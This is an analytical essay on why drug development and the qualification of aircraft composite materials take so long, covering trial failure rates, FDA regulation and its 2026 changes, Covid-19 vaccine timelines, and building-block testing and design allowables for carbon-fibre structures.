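Suppose a hypothesis about a target has a 20% chance of being right, and each drug based on it has a 33.4% chance of approval if the hypothesis is right. A single drug still has a 6.7% chance, as before. But 34 drugs aimed at that target together have only a 20% chance of producing an approval, and adding more can't raise it. Spreading 33 drugs over 11 unrelated targets, three to each, would give an 81% chance.

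Each failure is also evidence that the remaining drugs won't work. In this example, three failures lower the chance that the hypothesis is right from 20% to about 7%, and a fourth drug then has a 2.3% chance of approval. A company can use this information only if it sees the results before starting its own trials.

The insulin-like growth factor-1 receptor, or IGF-1R, is a protein on the cell surface that passes on growth signals. In the early 2000s many companies hoped that blocking it would stop tumours. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, found 16 drugs that blocked the receptor, from companies including Pfizer, Amgen, Merck and Roche. Between 2003 and 2021 these drugs went through 183 cancer trials with about 12,400 patients. The estimated cost was more than $1.6 billion, and regulators approved none of the 16 for cancer.

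The evidence from mice had been weak. Jentzsch and colleagues reviewed 62 published results from mice implanted with tumours and treated with one of the drugs. In half of these, the drug reduced tumour growth by less than 50%. Researchers often began treatment before the tumours were properly established, which makes a drug look better than it is, and most did not check whether the tumours grew back afterwards. In one study that did check, a prostate tumour regrew strongly as soon as treatment stopped.

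Other scientists have blamed the failures on cancer cells switching to different growth signals, or on companies not choosing the patients most likely to benefit. The second explanation is doubtful, because most of the trials seem to have used biomarkers (measurable signs such as a tumour mutation). Jentzsch and colleagues suspect that companies also copied one another. Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that blocks a different growth receptor, had been a great success, and managers needed new drugs to test. Sixteen companies took much the same approach, though the data can't show what their managers were thinking.

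One of the drugs, teprotumumab, later won approval for an eye condition linked to Graves disease, a thyroid disorder. Counting by drug would make it a success, while counting by drug and disease would also include its failures in cancer.

How often companies test wrong hypotheses is hard to measure directly. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, a modelling study from 2019, works backwards from the success rate. It assumes that 10% of programmes succeed in trials, that trials detect 80% of true relationships between a target and a disease, and that 5% of false ones pass by chance. If *g* is the share of hypotheses that are true, then

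0.8*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*) = 0.10,

so *g* is about 6.7%. This is still far better than guessing, since the study assumes that only 0.5% of all possible pairs of targets and diseases are true relationships.

The calculation probably understates the share of hypotheses that are true. It implies that nearly half of the successful drugs passed by chance, which is hard to believe when most drugs must do well in several trials. It also treats almost all failures as failures of the hypothesis, though drugs with a good target can turn out to be toxic or unprofitable. If false hypotheses almost never passed, and true ones led to an approved drug a third of the time, about 30% of hypotheses would be true, so companies would still be wrong about the target more than twice as often as they were right.

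### Cheaper research and fewer drugs per dollar

Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst who also worked on the IGF-1R study, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, many laboratory methods became much cheaper, and DNA sequencing improved even faster than computer chips. Scannell named the decline Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

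In 2012 he and his colleagues proposed several causes. New drugs have to compete with a growing stock of effective older ones, and regulators have become more cautious. Companies also habitually added staff and money, and relied too much on screening huge numbers of compounds against single targets.

A hundredfold fall is too large for clinical trial failures to explain. Filipova and colleagues found failure rates of about 90% in both the 1960s and the 2010s, so each attempt must have become far more expensive. Higher costs don't necessarily mean longer delays, because a company can spend more on a trial without making it longer.

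Scannell's later argument, about predictive validity, is more relevant to delay. Predictive validity is how well results from laboratory tests and animal models match what happens in people. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes it as perhaps the major bottleneck in productivity.

Suppose a laboratory scores compounds with a model and picks the one with the highest score. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and the real benefit in patients, with both following a normal distribution. The chosen compound's expected benefit is *r* times its expected score, with both measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The expected top score is about 3.24 standard deviations above average for 1,000 compounds and about 3.85 for 10,000.

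With a correlation of 0.4, testing 1,000 compounds gives an expected benefit of 1.30, and testing 10,000 gives 1.54. Raising the correlation to 0.5 gives 1.62 with only 1,000 compounds. A modest improvement in the model therefore helps more than testing ten times as many compounds, which may be why cheaper screening has done so little to increase the number of new drugs.

Filipova and colleagues argue that animal tests are a large part of the problem. In the studies they reviewed, about 77% of failures had biological causes, mostly too little benefit or too much harm, and the rest had commercial or other causes. All of these drugs had done well enough in animals to be tried in people. Several of the reviewers work for organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives, although the team registered its methods in advance. Their figures show that many drugs pass animal tests and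 later fail, but not how many bad drugs the tests keep out or whether the alternatives would do better.

Drug candidates seem to succeed more often when researchers know which patients are likely to respond. Wong and colleagues found a success rate of 10.3% when trials used biomarkers to choose patients, compared with 5.5% when they did not. Part of the difference may arise because researchers can find a useful biomarker only when they already understand the disease fairly well.

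### Waiting for the science

Drugs may fail so often because companies start before anyone understands the target. McNamee and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their counts of publications, which put the median time from the start of rapid research on a target to approval at 36 years. Research on a new target usually begins slowly, then grows exponentially and finally levels off. They described this with the curve

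log *N* = log *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *N* is the total number of publications by year *t*, *L* is the limit it approaches, *r* is the growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Exponential growth begins about 1.32/*r* years before the midpoint and ends about 1.32/*r* years after it. McNamee and colleagues treat the end of exponential growth as the point when the science is mature.

The study started with 138 drugs, but the curve fitted the research behind only 102 of them. That research took a median of 25 years to mature, and none of the 102 drugs was approved before its research had matured. The 29 drugs that entered human trials before that point took an average of 11.5 years to reach approval, compared with 8.5 years for the 73 that entered later.

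Cancer shows a similar pattern. US funding for cancer research rose sharply after 1971, but the number of new drugs did not begin to climb until the late 1980s. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found that the first approvals of drugs designed around a target, or made from biological molecules such as antibodies, came an average of 44 years after rapid research began. The science took about 30 of those years to mature, and the first approvals came another 14 years later, so mature science was not enough by itself.

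The evidence linking mature science to faster trials is limited because McNamee and colleagues studied only drugs that succeeded. They warn that their data do not show that immature science causes failure. Publications are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a promising drug in trials leads scientists to write more papers about its target.

Some drugs come from screening compounds for a useful effect without knowing the target, so the maturity of research on the target should matter less for them. Yet in the same study, the early starters among these drugs took 13.0 years, against 9.5 for the others, a gap at least as large as the one for all drugs. With only 15 such drugs, the difference could be chance, or it could mean that something other than maturity, such as the kind of disease, explains the pattern.

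Even so, if the count starts with basic research, immature science probably causes more delay than testing, because 28 of the 36 years pass before the first human trial. After that trial begins, each approval takes 68 programme-years, made up of 15 attempts at 4.5 years each, so halving either the number of attempts or the time per attempt would halve the total.

Slow testing also holds back scientific understanding, because often only a trial in patients can show that a hypothesis is wrong. Companies first gave an IGF-1R drug to cancer patients in 2003 and began Phase III trials in 2008, but the number of new trials kept rising until 2012. If each trial had taken months instead of years, many of the later ones might never have started.

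## How much of the delay regulators cause

The delay regulators cause is the time they take to review, about a year, plus the time companies spend on tests they would not otherwise run. Nobody has measured the time spent on those extra tests directly, so the best evidence comes from cases where regulators changed their requirements.

### The drug lag debate

Until 1962, an American company had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded with a law that required companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval. The law called for "investigations", and the agency took the plural to mean at least two trials.

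By the early 1970s critics were blaming the 1962 law for a "drug lag" between the United States and Europe. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs had reached British patients first. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have launched without it. They had actually launched fewer than half that number. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

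Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, stricter American rules could have halved productivity, while something common to both countries cut it by two thirds. Some of the missing drugs were also no loss, since the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that companies had launched between 1938 and 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

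Slow reviews were easier to fix. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency hired more reviewers and agreed to deadlines. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, according to MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020).

Jonathan Darrow and colleagues at Harvard found in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020) that the total time from permission to start human trials to approval stayed at about eight years. Since reviews became more than two years shorter, the time between that permission and the application must have grown by about as much.

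By one measure, the FDA was asking for less evidence while this happened. The share of approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials, the trials a company relies on to prove its case, fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 52.8% in 2015–2017. Companies were also developing more drugs for rare diseases, which have few patients to recruit. The Hospitalist reported that Darrow and colleagues could not tell whether development would have become even slower without the FDA's faster programmes.

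A newer study, *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas et al., 2026), suggests that companies now cause more of the lag between countries than regulators do. It followed 241 drugs through five regulators. Median review times ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months in the European Union. The differences in when companies applied were larger. Companies applied to the FDA first for 70% of the drugs, and applied to the Australian regulator a median of 18.5 months after their first application anywhere. They tended to apply sooner in large markets and when a drug was clearly better than existing ones.

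### What the faster programmes save

In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) analysed 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median drug took 8.3 years from first human test to approval. They used a regression to estimate how development time varied with each of the FDA's programmes, holding the others constant.

| Regulatory factor | Difference in years, first human test to approval | 95% confidence interval |
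|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | −3.0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
| Breakthrough designation | −1.3 | −2.6 to 0.0 |
| Orphan designation, for rare diseases | +1.5 | +0.4 to +2.6 |
| More than one review cycle | +1.8 | +0.4 to +3.2 |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit later. The three-year difference roughly indicates how much time the choice of endpoint can add, but the FDA could not save that much on every drug. About 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, which tend to reach patients sooner even through standard approval, and many diseases have no usable surrogate. Accelerated approval also postpones some testing until after launch rather than eliminating it.

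A drug needs a second review cycle when the FDA turns down the first application. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, 2014) examined why this happened between 2000 and 2012. Common reasons were doubts about the dose and the use of endpoints that did not reflect a real benefit to patients. Much of this delay therefore began with choices that companies made years earlier. Second cycles are also fairly rare now. In 2025 the FDA approved 85% of its new drugs in the first cycle, according to RAPS. If the other 15% were each delayed by 1.8 years, the average delay per approved drug was about three months.

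Priority review, which cuts the FDA's target for a decision from ten months to six, shortened reviews by 103 days but had no detectable effect on total time. Companies have still paid $100 million or more for a transferable voucher that entitles a drug to priority review. At $100 million, a voucher costs nearly $1 million for each day cut from the review.

Hediger and colleagues found that the faster programmes have since lost their advantage in the United States. They compared the time from first human test to reimbursement for drugs that used at least one expedited pathway and drugs that used none. In 2014–2017, the expedited drugs took 8.93 years and the others 9.17, as Al-Faruque reported. In 2021–2024, the expedited drugs took 9.35 years and the others 9.22.

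Both studies could be right. Hediger and colleagues put all the pathways in one group, so a drug that got only a faster review counts the same as one that skipped years of trials. The group also includes most new drugs, since 81% used at least one such programme in 2018. It includes many slow projects, such as drugs for rare diseases. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that 90% of the rare-disease drugs the FDA approved between June 2020 and May 2023 had expedited status. Brown and colleagues adjusted for rare diseases, but a comparison of medians does not.

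### Testing that companies would do anyway

American makers of dietary supplements do not have to prove that their products work, and few run large trials. They usually cannot patent the ingredients, though, so they have less to gain from a good result than drug companies do.

Off-label prescribing is a closer comparison. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others. In 2006 David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated that such uses made up 21% of American prescriptions for common drugs, and that most had little or no scientific support. Many doctors evidently do not wait for the kind of trial the FDA requires.

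Payers are harder to satisfy than regulators. In every country that Papanicolas and colleagues studied outside the United States, a public body assesses how much a new drug adds to existing treatments, and the results affect its price. A company that wants to sell an expensive drug there needs a convincing trial, even if the local regulator would accept less. Companies also have their own reasons to run Phase II, which helps them drop failures before they pay for Phase III.

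Without a legal requirement, companies would probably still run most early trials and many Phase III trials of expensive drugs. They would have most reason to skip long trials that count deaths or fractures, if doctors and payers would accept a surrogate endpoint instead. For a drug with a usable surrogate, regulators could account for as much as four years out of nine: three for the slower endpoint and one for the review. For a drug without one, they might account for little more than the year of review.

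### The Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 governments, regulators and companies all tried to remove delays in developing Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech gave their vaccine to the first volunteers on 23 April, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December, less than eight months later. The FDA took three weeks of that time to decide. Emergency use has a lower legal standard than full approval, which followed in August 2021.

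The companies overlapped steps that usually follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech wrote one protocol covering all three phases, and they started the large trial in July, within days of choosing which version of the vaccine to test. Regulators read results as they arrived. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government paid for much of Moderna's development and manufacturing, and would have lost the money if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer paid for its own development, but it had a $1.95 billion government order that depended on FDA authorisation. Much of the basic science was also already done, because earlier work on the related viruses SARS and MERS had shown researchers which protein to target.

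Speed also depended on how many people were catching the virus. About 43,000 people joined the Pfizer trial, and its main result came from 170 cases of Covid-19, of which 162 were in the placebo group. That group was observed for about 2,200 person-years after the second dose, so people without the vaccine fell ill at a rate of about 7.3% a year. Participants had to be observed for only six weeks on average. At a tenth of the infection rate, they would have had to be observed for more than a year. By November, the FDA's requirement for a median of two months of safety follow-up was delaying the application about as much as the wait for cases.

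Regulators can repeat the fast reviews of the pandemic for some drugs. In 2010, the FDA approved the cancer drug cabazitaxel in 78 days. But a reviewer who puts one application first has to put others aside, so the agency could not review every drug this quickly without many more staff.

Companies can also overlap trial phases again, if somebody pays for the failures. Chancellor's figures show that 72% of drug programmes that enter Phase II go no further. A company that always started Phase III without waiting for Phase II results would spend nearly three quarters of its Phase III money on drugs it would otherwise have dropped. Governments accepted this kind of waste in 2020 because each month of the pandemic cost far more than a few unused factories.

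No government can make a disease produce cases as quickly as Covid-19 did. A trial that counted fractures would still have taken years, even with the money and FDA cooperation that the Covid-19 trials had.

### The American changes of 2026

In February 2026 the FDA said that it would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological drugs, gave the reasons in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). A company still needs supporting evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. The FDA may ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial measured only a surrogate endpoint.

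A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of beating a placebo by luck in one trial, and a 0.06% chance of doing so in two. Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology gives other ways to catch such flukes, and that two badly designed trials are no better than one. The second trial matters more when fewer of the drugs in final testing work. If 60% work and a trial detects 90% of those, about 1.8% of the drugs that pass one trial would be useless. If only 20% work, 10% of the drugs that pass one trial would be useless, compared with 0.3% of those that pass two.

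The FDA's new single-trial default will probably save more money than time. Companies often run two pivotal trials at the same time, so dropping one may not shorten development. Many had already stopped running the second. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that approvals since 2017 have most often rested on one study. In *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), BioCentury doubts there will be the "surge" in drug development that Prasad and Makary expect.

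Companies also cannot be sure how far to rely on the FDA's single-trial policy. A former associate commissioner complained to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that the agency published no detailed guidance with the announcement. Other countries may also continue to ask for more. Lawyers told STAT that it was unclear whether the FDA could ignore the two-trial standard altogether.

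Another scheme was meant to shorten the review itself. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that served national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing, and promised a decision on those drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. It awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Eight months is about 8% of the 8.3 years a typical drug takes from first human test to approval.

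Critics complained that the scheme favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. A former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS). Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the agency had shelved the scheme. The health department denies this, but the FDA has issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May. The agency would also have trouble speeding up many reviews at once, since it has more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

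### Starting human trials in the United States and Australia

The FDA also wants companies to reach their first human trial sooner. *FDA Actions to Accelerate and Modernize Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* describes a pilot, proposed in June 2026, in which universities and contract research firms would help companies prepare their applications and submit them in parts. The FDA was still planning the pilot in August. It has also clarified which manufacturing data a first trial needs, and it estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by leaving out the rest. Because the FDA has only 30 days to object to a first trial, companies may lose far more time guessing what it requires than waiting for its decision.

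The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase I trials may take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. It attributes the delay partly to unclear requirements, but also to ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals and slow enrolment. The last three would remain even if the FDA approved every application immediately.

Most early drug trials in Australia can start without the drug regulator's approval. An ethics committee reviews the science and safety, and the company then notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Teslo reports that hospitals there can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as hospitals in the United States. That estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gap.

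The notification system has not given Australian patients first access to finished drugs. Papanicolas and colleagues followed 241 drugs, and companies submitted none of them to the Australian regulator first.

### Drugs approved too early

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, largely on the evidence of one trial. The company then had to confirm the benefit in a larger trial, but American women could already get the drug and had little reason to risk receiving a placebo, so it recruited most of the participants in Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, after doctors had prescribed the drug for 12 years.

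The FDA gave Avastin, a cancer drug, accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no sign that patients lived longer, and the FDA revoked that approval in 2011. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, came to market in 2023 at $3.2 million per patient. Several children died after treatment, which raised doubts about its safety and benefit, according to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026).

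Prasad and Makary point out that the FDA also approved harmful and ineffective drugs when it normally asked for two trials. But Phase III stops many drugs that looked good in Phase II. By Chancellor's figures, 45% of the programmes that enter Phase III do not get through it, some for commercial reasons. If companies could sell drugs straight after Phase II, patients would get the good ones about three years sooner, along with nearly as many drugs that Phase III would have stopped.

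## Qualifying a structural material: carbon-fibre composites in aircraft

Researchers at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment made strong, stiff carbon fibres in the mid-1960s. The Boeing 787, the first large airliner with a mostly carbon-fibre wing and fuselage, entered service in 2011. Over the roughly 45 years between, aircraft makers gradually extended the material's use from parts whose loss an aircraft could survive to its main load-bearing structure.

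Carbon-fibre composites are carbon fibres set in a plastic resin. They are lighter than aluminium for the same strength, so aircraft built with them need less fuel. But they fail in different ways than aluminium does, and engineers had to learn those ways.

### From spoilers to wings

Rolls-Royce tried to skip some of the steps in the late 1960s, when it designed carbon-fibre fan blades for its RB211 jet engine. The blades broke when engineers fired dead birds at them, so the company switched to titanium. In 1971 the cost of developing the engine helped to bankrupt the company.

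NASA and the American aircraft makers first used composites in less critical parts. *An Assessment of the State-of-the-Art in the Design and Manufacturing* (Harris, Starnes and Shuart, 2001) describes a programme that put composite parts on airliners between 1972 and 1986, beginning with lightly loaded ones such as fairings and spoilers. Airlines were flying 350 of these parts by 1987, and the parts had flown 5.3 million hours by 1993. Lightning and careless ground crews damaged some of them, but fatigue and weather did not weaken them. The results matched those of a ten-year ground test, which gave later designers good reason to trust such tests.

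Tail parts were harder to qualify. All three of the programme's major flight components broke too early in ground tests, and their makers had to redesign them. Harris and colleagues attribute these failures to an incomplete understanding of how differently metals and composites fail. Ground tests of the composite tail fin for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner lasted from September 1979 to August 1982 (Jackson and Dorward, 1982, *Advanced Manufacturing Development of a Composite Empennage Component for L-1011 Aircraft*).

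| Entered service | Composite parts | What the makers had to show |
|---|---|---|
| From 1972 | Fairings, spoilers and other small parts | The material survives years of weather and daily use |
| 1985 | Tail fin of the Airbus A310 | A heavily loaded part is strong enough, even with damage that nobody has noticed |
| 1988 | Whole tail of the Airbus A320 | The same for a complete tail in regular production |
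| 1995 | Tail and floor beams of the Boeing 777 | The same for a larger aircraft and a tougher resin |
| 2011 | Wings and fuselage of the Boeing 787 | The main structure also withstands lightning, fire and collisions with ground vehicles |
| 2015 | Wings and fuselage of the Airbus A350 | The same for a different design |

Composites made up about 10% of the 777's structure by weight, and Boeing planned to raise that to more than 50% in the 787. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing had chosen Toray, which made the material for the 777's tail, to supply the material for the 787's main structure as well.

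Testing took up only part of the 45 years. Manufacturers could take each big step only when they launched a new aircraft, which they rarely do. In 2001 Harris and colleagues named cost as the barrier to using more composites in main structures, because the parts were more expensive than aluminium ones and nobody could reliably predict development costs.

### Why composites need so much testing

A company can buy aluminium sheet whose strength the supplier has already measured, but when it builds in carbon fibre, it makes the material and the part at the same time. Workers or machines stack thin layers of prepreg, fibre already soaked in half-cured resin, and then harden the stack under heat and pressure. Bad timing or low pressure can leave bubbles or weak resin inside a part even when its shape is correct. *Composite Aircraft Structure* (AC 20-107B, 2009), the US Federal Aviation Administration's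 main guidance on the subject, warns that the strength of the finished material "may vary greatly" with the method of manufacture.

Strength also depends on the layup, meaning the number of layers and the direction of the fibres in each. Carbon fibres are very strong along their length, but only the resin holds them together sideways. A wing panel with most of its fibres running towards the wing tip therefore behaves almost like a different material from one with fibres running equally in all directions.

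Resin slowly absorbs water from the air, and wet resin softens at a lower temperature. A hot, damp panel may crumple under a load it could carry when dry. For some other kinds of failure, cold and dry conditions are worse, so engineers have to test in more than one environment.

Damage to a composite may be impossible to see. A heavy tool dropped on an aluminium wing leaves a dent, but a composite panel can spring back into shape with its inner layers torn apart. The rules therefore link the strength a damaged part must keep to how soon someone will find the damage. Limit load is the highest load the aircraft should ever meet in service, and ultimate load is 1.5 times as high. A part with damage that inspectors would miss must carry ultimate load for the aircraft's whole life. If inspectors would find the damage at the next scheduled check, the part must still carry more than limit load until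 then. After a bird strike that the pilots know about, the part only has to be strong enough for the aircraft to finish the flight and land safely.

Glued joints have a worse version of the same problem, because a joint can look perfect and bear almost no load. In 2009 the FAA knew of no inspection method that could reliably find such joints in production. The manufacturer has to prove the gluing process in advance and then keep to it.

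### The building-block method

Testing a whole wing in every combination of layup, temperature, moisture and damage would cost too much, and calculation alone isn't accurate enough. Engineers therefore test many small pieces and a few large ones. The Composite Materials Handbook, the industry's standard reference, calls this the building-block approach. In the 2002 edition, which the US military published, the chapter *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures* includes a detailed example from the Boeing 777.

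The smallest pieces are coupons, usually flat strips that a machine pulls or crushes until they break. Elements are simple structural pieces, such as a bolted joint. Details are design features, such as the point where a stiffener ends, and subcomponents are larger assemblies, such as a stiffened panel. A component is a major section, such as a wing or a tail fin. At each level, engineers predict the result from what they learned at the level below, then run the test. If the prediction is wrong, they change the design or the calculation before moving on.

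For the 777's tail, Boeing tested coupons and elements from up to 16 batches of material, in about 25 layups and at temperatures from −54 °C to 71 °C. It then ran about 300 subcomponent tests.

| Subcomponents of the 777 tail | Tests |
|---|---|
| Major bolted joints | 110 |
| Rib details | 90 |
| Edges of the spars (the main beams), crushed lengthwise | 50 |
| Stiffened skin panels, including repaired ones | 42 |
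| Other panels, beams and stiffener ends | 12 |

The next level of testing used a horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which Boeing built before production began. Engineers first gave it barely visible damage. They put it through 50,000 simulated flights, then another 50,000, with all loads raised by 15%, and the damage did not grow. They then added visible damage and simulated 8,000 more flights. After that they sawed through some of the main supports and checked that the stabiliser could still carry 70% of limit load. Finally they repaired it, loaded it to the ultimate level and kept increasing the load until it broke, above the required load.

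An aircraft making five flights a day would need 27 years to make 50,000 flights. A test rig can simulate them far faster because it applies only the loads and skips the hours of cruising. Raising the loads by 15% also saves time. Composites vary a lot in how many load cycles they survive, so proving their reliability at normal loads could take many simulated lifetimes. Because a small increase in load shortens a composite's life considerably, two lifetimes at 115% of normal loads were enough.

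Aircraft makers, like drug companies, run some tests that no regulator demands. Certification required Boeing to test a production stabiliser only up to limit load. The company also put one through 120,000 simulated flights, mainly to check the metal parts, and then broke it to learn how much margin the design had for a heavier aircraft.

Boeing used the same method for the 787. It started with coupons and elements, and by July 2006 it had a 55,000-pound (25-tonne) full-scale wing section ready for testing (Boeing, 2006). FlightGlobal reported that engineers later loaded a full-scale wing box until it broke. Even so, a 2009 test on a complete airframe damaged the join between the wing and the fuselage at a load it should have survived. Boeing had to strengthen the join, and the first flight slipped by nearly six months.

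American rules let a manufacturer deliver aircraft before the full-scale fatigue test, the longest of the tests, is over, as long as no aircraft makes more than half the number of flights already simulated on the test airframe. The test airframe therefore always has more wear than any aircraft in service, a safeguard that accelerated approval of drugs lacks.

### The arithmetic of design allowables

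Two test coupons from the same panel rarely break at the same load. Designers therefore use a design allowable, a value below the average strength that almost all of the material should exceed. They can't use the average itself because half of the material would be weaker.

Aircraft engineers use two standard allowables, the B-basis value, which at least 90% of the material exceeds, and the A-basis value, which at least 99% exceeds, both with 95% confidence. Designers need A-basis values where the failure of a single part could bring down the aircraft, and can use B-basis values where other parts would take over the load. Engineers calculate both values from a sample, which might by chance be stronger than the material as a whole. The 95% confidence level means that if they repeated the sampling and testing many times, at least 95% of the calculated values would be low enough for the required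 share of the material to exceed them.

The simplest method is to break *n* coupons and use the weakest result. This goes wrong only if every coupon happens to come from the strongest 90% of the material, because then even the weakest result is too high. If the coupons are independent, the probability of that is

0.9ⁿ.

The probability 0.9ⁿ is 5.2% with 28 coupons and 4.7% with 29, so a B-basis value takes 29. For an A-basis value the probability is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 coupons. Covering 99% of the material instead of 90% therefore takes about ten times as many tests. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* has tables of these numbers for other percentages.

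Engineers can manage with fewer coupons if they know roughly how strength varies. MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, another chapter of the 2002 handbook, has an example in which strength follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 125. The true 10th percentile is then

1,000 − (1.282 × 125) ≈ 840 MPa.

An engineer with unlimited data could use 840. The standard correction for a small sample lowers the B-basis value to about 710 on average with ten coupons and about 780 with 30. A company that tests more can therefore assume a higher strength and build a lighter aircraft from the same material. Using the weakest of 29 coupons as the B-basis value would give only about 750 on average, because this method ignores every other result.

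All of this holds only if the coupons represent the material the factory will use later. Composites often vary from batch to batch, so testing 29 coupons from one batch reveals little about the next. Boeing therefore tested as many as 16 batches.

Measuring ten properties under four combinations of heat and moisture, with 29 coupons for each property in each combination, would take 1,160 coupons for a single layup. Carl Rousseau, an engineer who defended the building-block method in CompositesWorld, put the usual total at 1,500 to 3,000 coupons for each form of a material. He thought better statistical pooling could cut this by up to 75%.

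Rousseau also pointed out that coupons are cheap. He estimated that full-scale test articles account for half the cost of certification testing, details and subcomponents for a third, and coupons for about a sixth, or perhaps $500,000 per material. Cutting the number of coupons by 75% would then save about an eighth of the testing cost.

### When the resin or the process changes

A company that has finished all this work has qualified only one material, made in one way. If the supplier changes the resin, or even the surface treatment of the fibre, the FAA treats the result as a new material. The company then has to set new design values and test larger pieces as well as coupons. A licensed copy of the original fibre also counts as new, even if its makers believe it is identical.

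This also applies to improvements. The FAA gives the example of a newer carbon fibre that is more than 20% stronger when pulled. It may bond differently to the resin, which can change how the part behaves around a bolt hole. The new material could pass every test in the original specification and still produce a part that fails.

Smaller changes usually need less work. If the ingredients stay the same and only the prepreg machine changes, coupon tests may be enough to show that the old values still hold. A new way of hardening the part may or may not count as a small change. Clarkson (2019) compared two heating cycles for a single carbon fabric and resin in *Solvay (Formerly Advanced Composites Group) MTM45-1/CF0525-36%RW (3K PW AS4 Fabric)*, and that comparison needed its own testing and statistical report.

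These rules give companies a strong reason to keep an old material. A better resin has to save enough weight or money to justify the cost of the new tests, which it may not do on an aircraft already in production.

Until the 1990s companies also repeated one another's work, because each aircraft maker qualified the same materials for itself. In 1995 NASA started a programme for small aircraft that developed a way to share the results. Its successor, the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP) at Wichita State University, began work in 2005. The FAA accepted NCAMP's method in a memo, *Acceptance of Composite Specifications and Design Values Developed using the NCAMP Process* (2010). Europe's regulator accepted it in 2014, subject to its usual review of each project, according to AviationPros' *European Aviation Safety Agency Announces Acceptance of NCAMP Material Certification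 Process* (2014).

An aircraft maker can now choose a material from NCAMP's public database and run far fewer tests to show that its own factory gets the same properties. A typical plan for establishing the original B-basis value uses at least 18 coupons from three batches for each property and condition. A company reusing that value may need only about eight coupons from one batch.

Sharing helps small companies most, since they could rarely afford a full qualification. It doesn't help much above the coupon level, because a joint or a stiffened panel is specific to one company's design. A firm that uses NCAMP's values still has to build its own joints and panels and test them to failure.

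### Tests that take years

Most composite tests are quick once the sample is ready. A machine can break a sample in minutes, and a company that wants to finish sooner can buy more machines. Spending more helps much less when a material has properties that show up only with time.

Creep, the slow stretching of a material under a steady load, is the clearest case of a property that takes a long time to test. In metals it matters mainly at high temperatures, so engineers hang a load on a metal bar in a furnace and wait for it to stretch or break. Researchers can collect the events in a clinical trial sooner by enrolling more patients, but engineers who test more bars for one year still cannot observe what happens in the tenth.

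Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, has been on the market since the 1970s. Reactor designers wanted it for a new generation of very hot nuclear reactors. To get it into the American engineering code for such reactors, Idaho National Laboratory led a testing programme that took about 12 years and cost about $15 million. The code's committee approved the alloy in 2019 for temperatures up to 950 °C and a total of 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. It was the first new material for high-temperature reactors in about 30 years.

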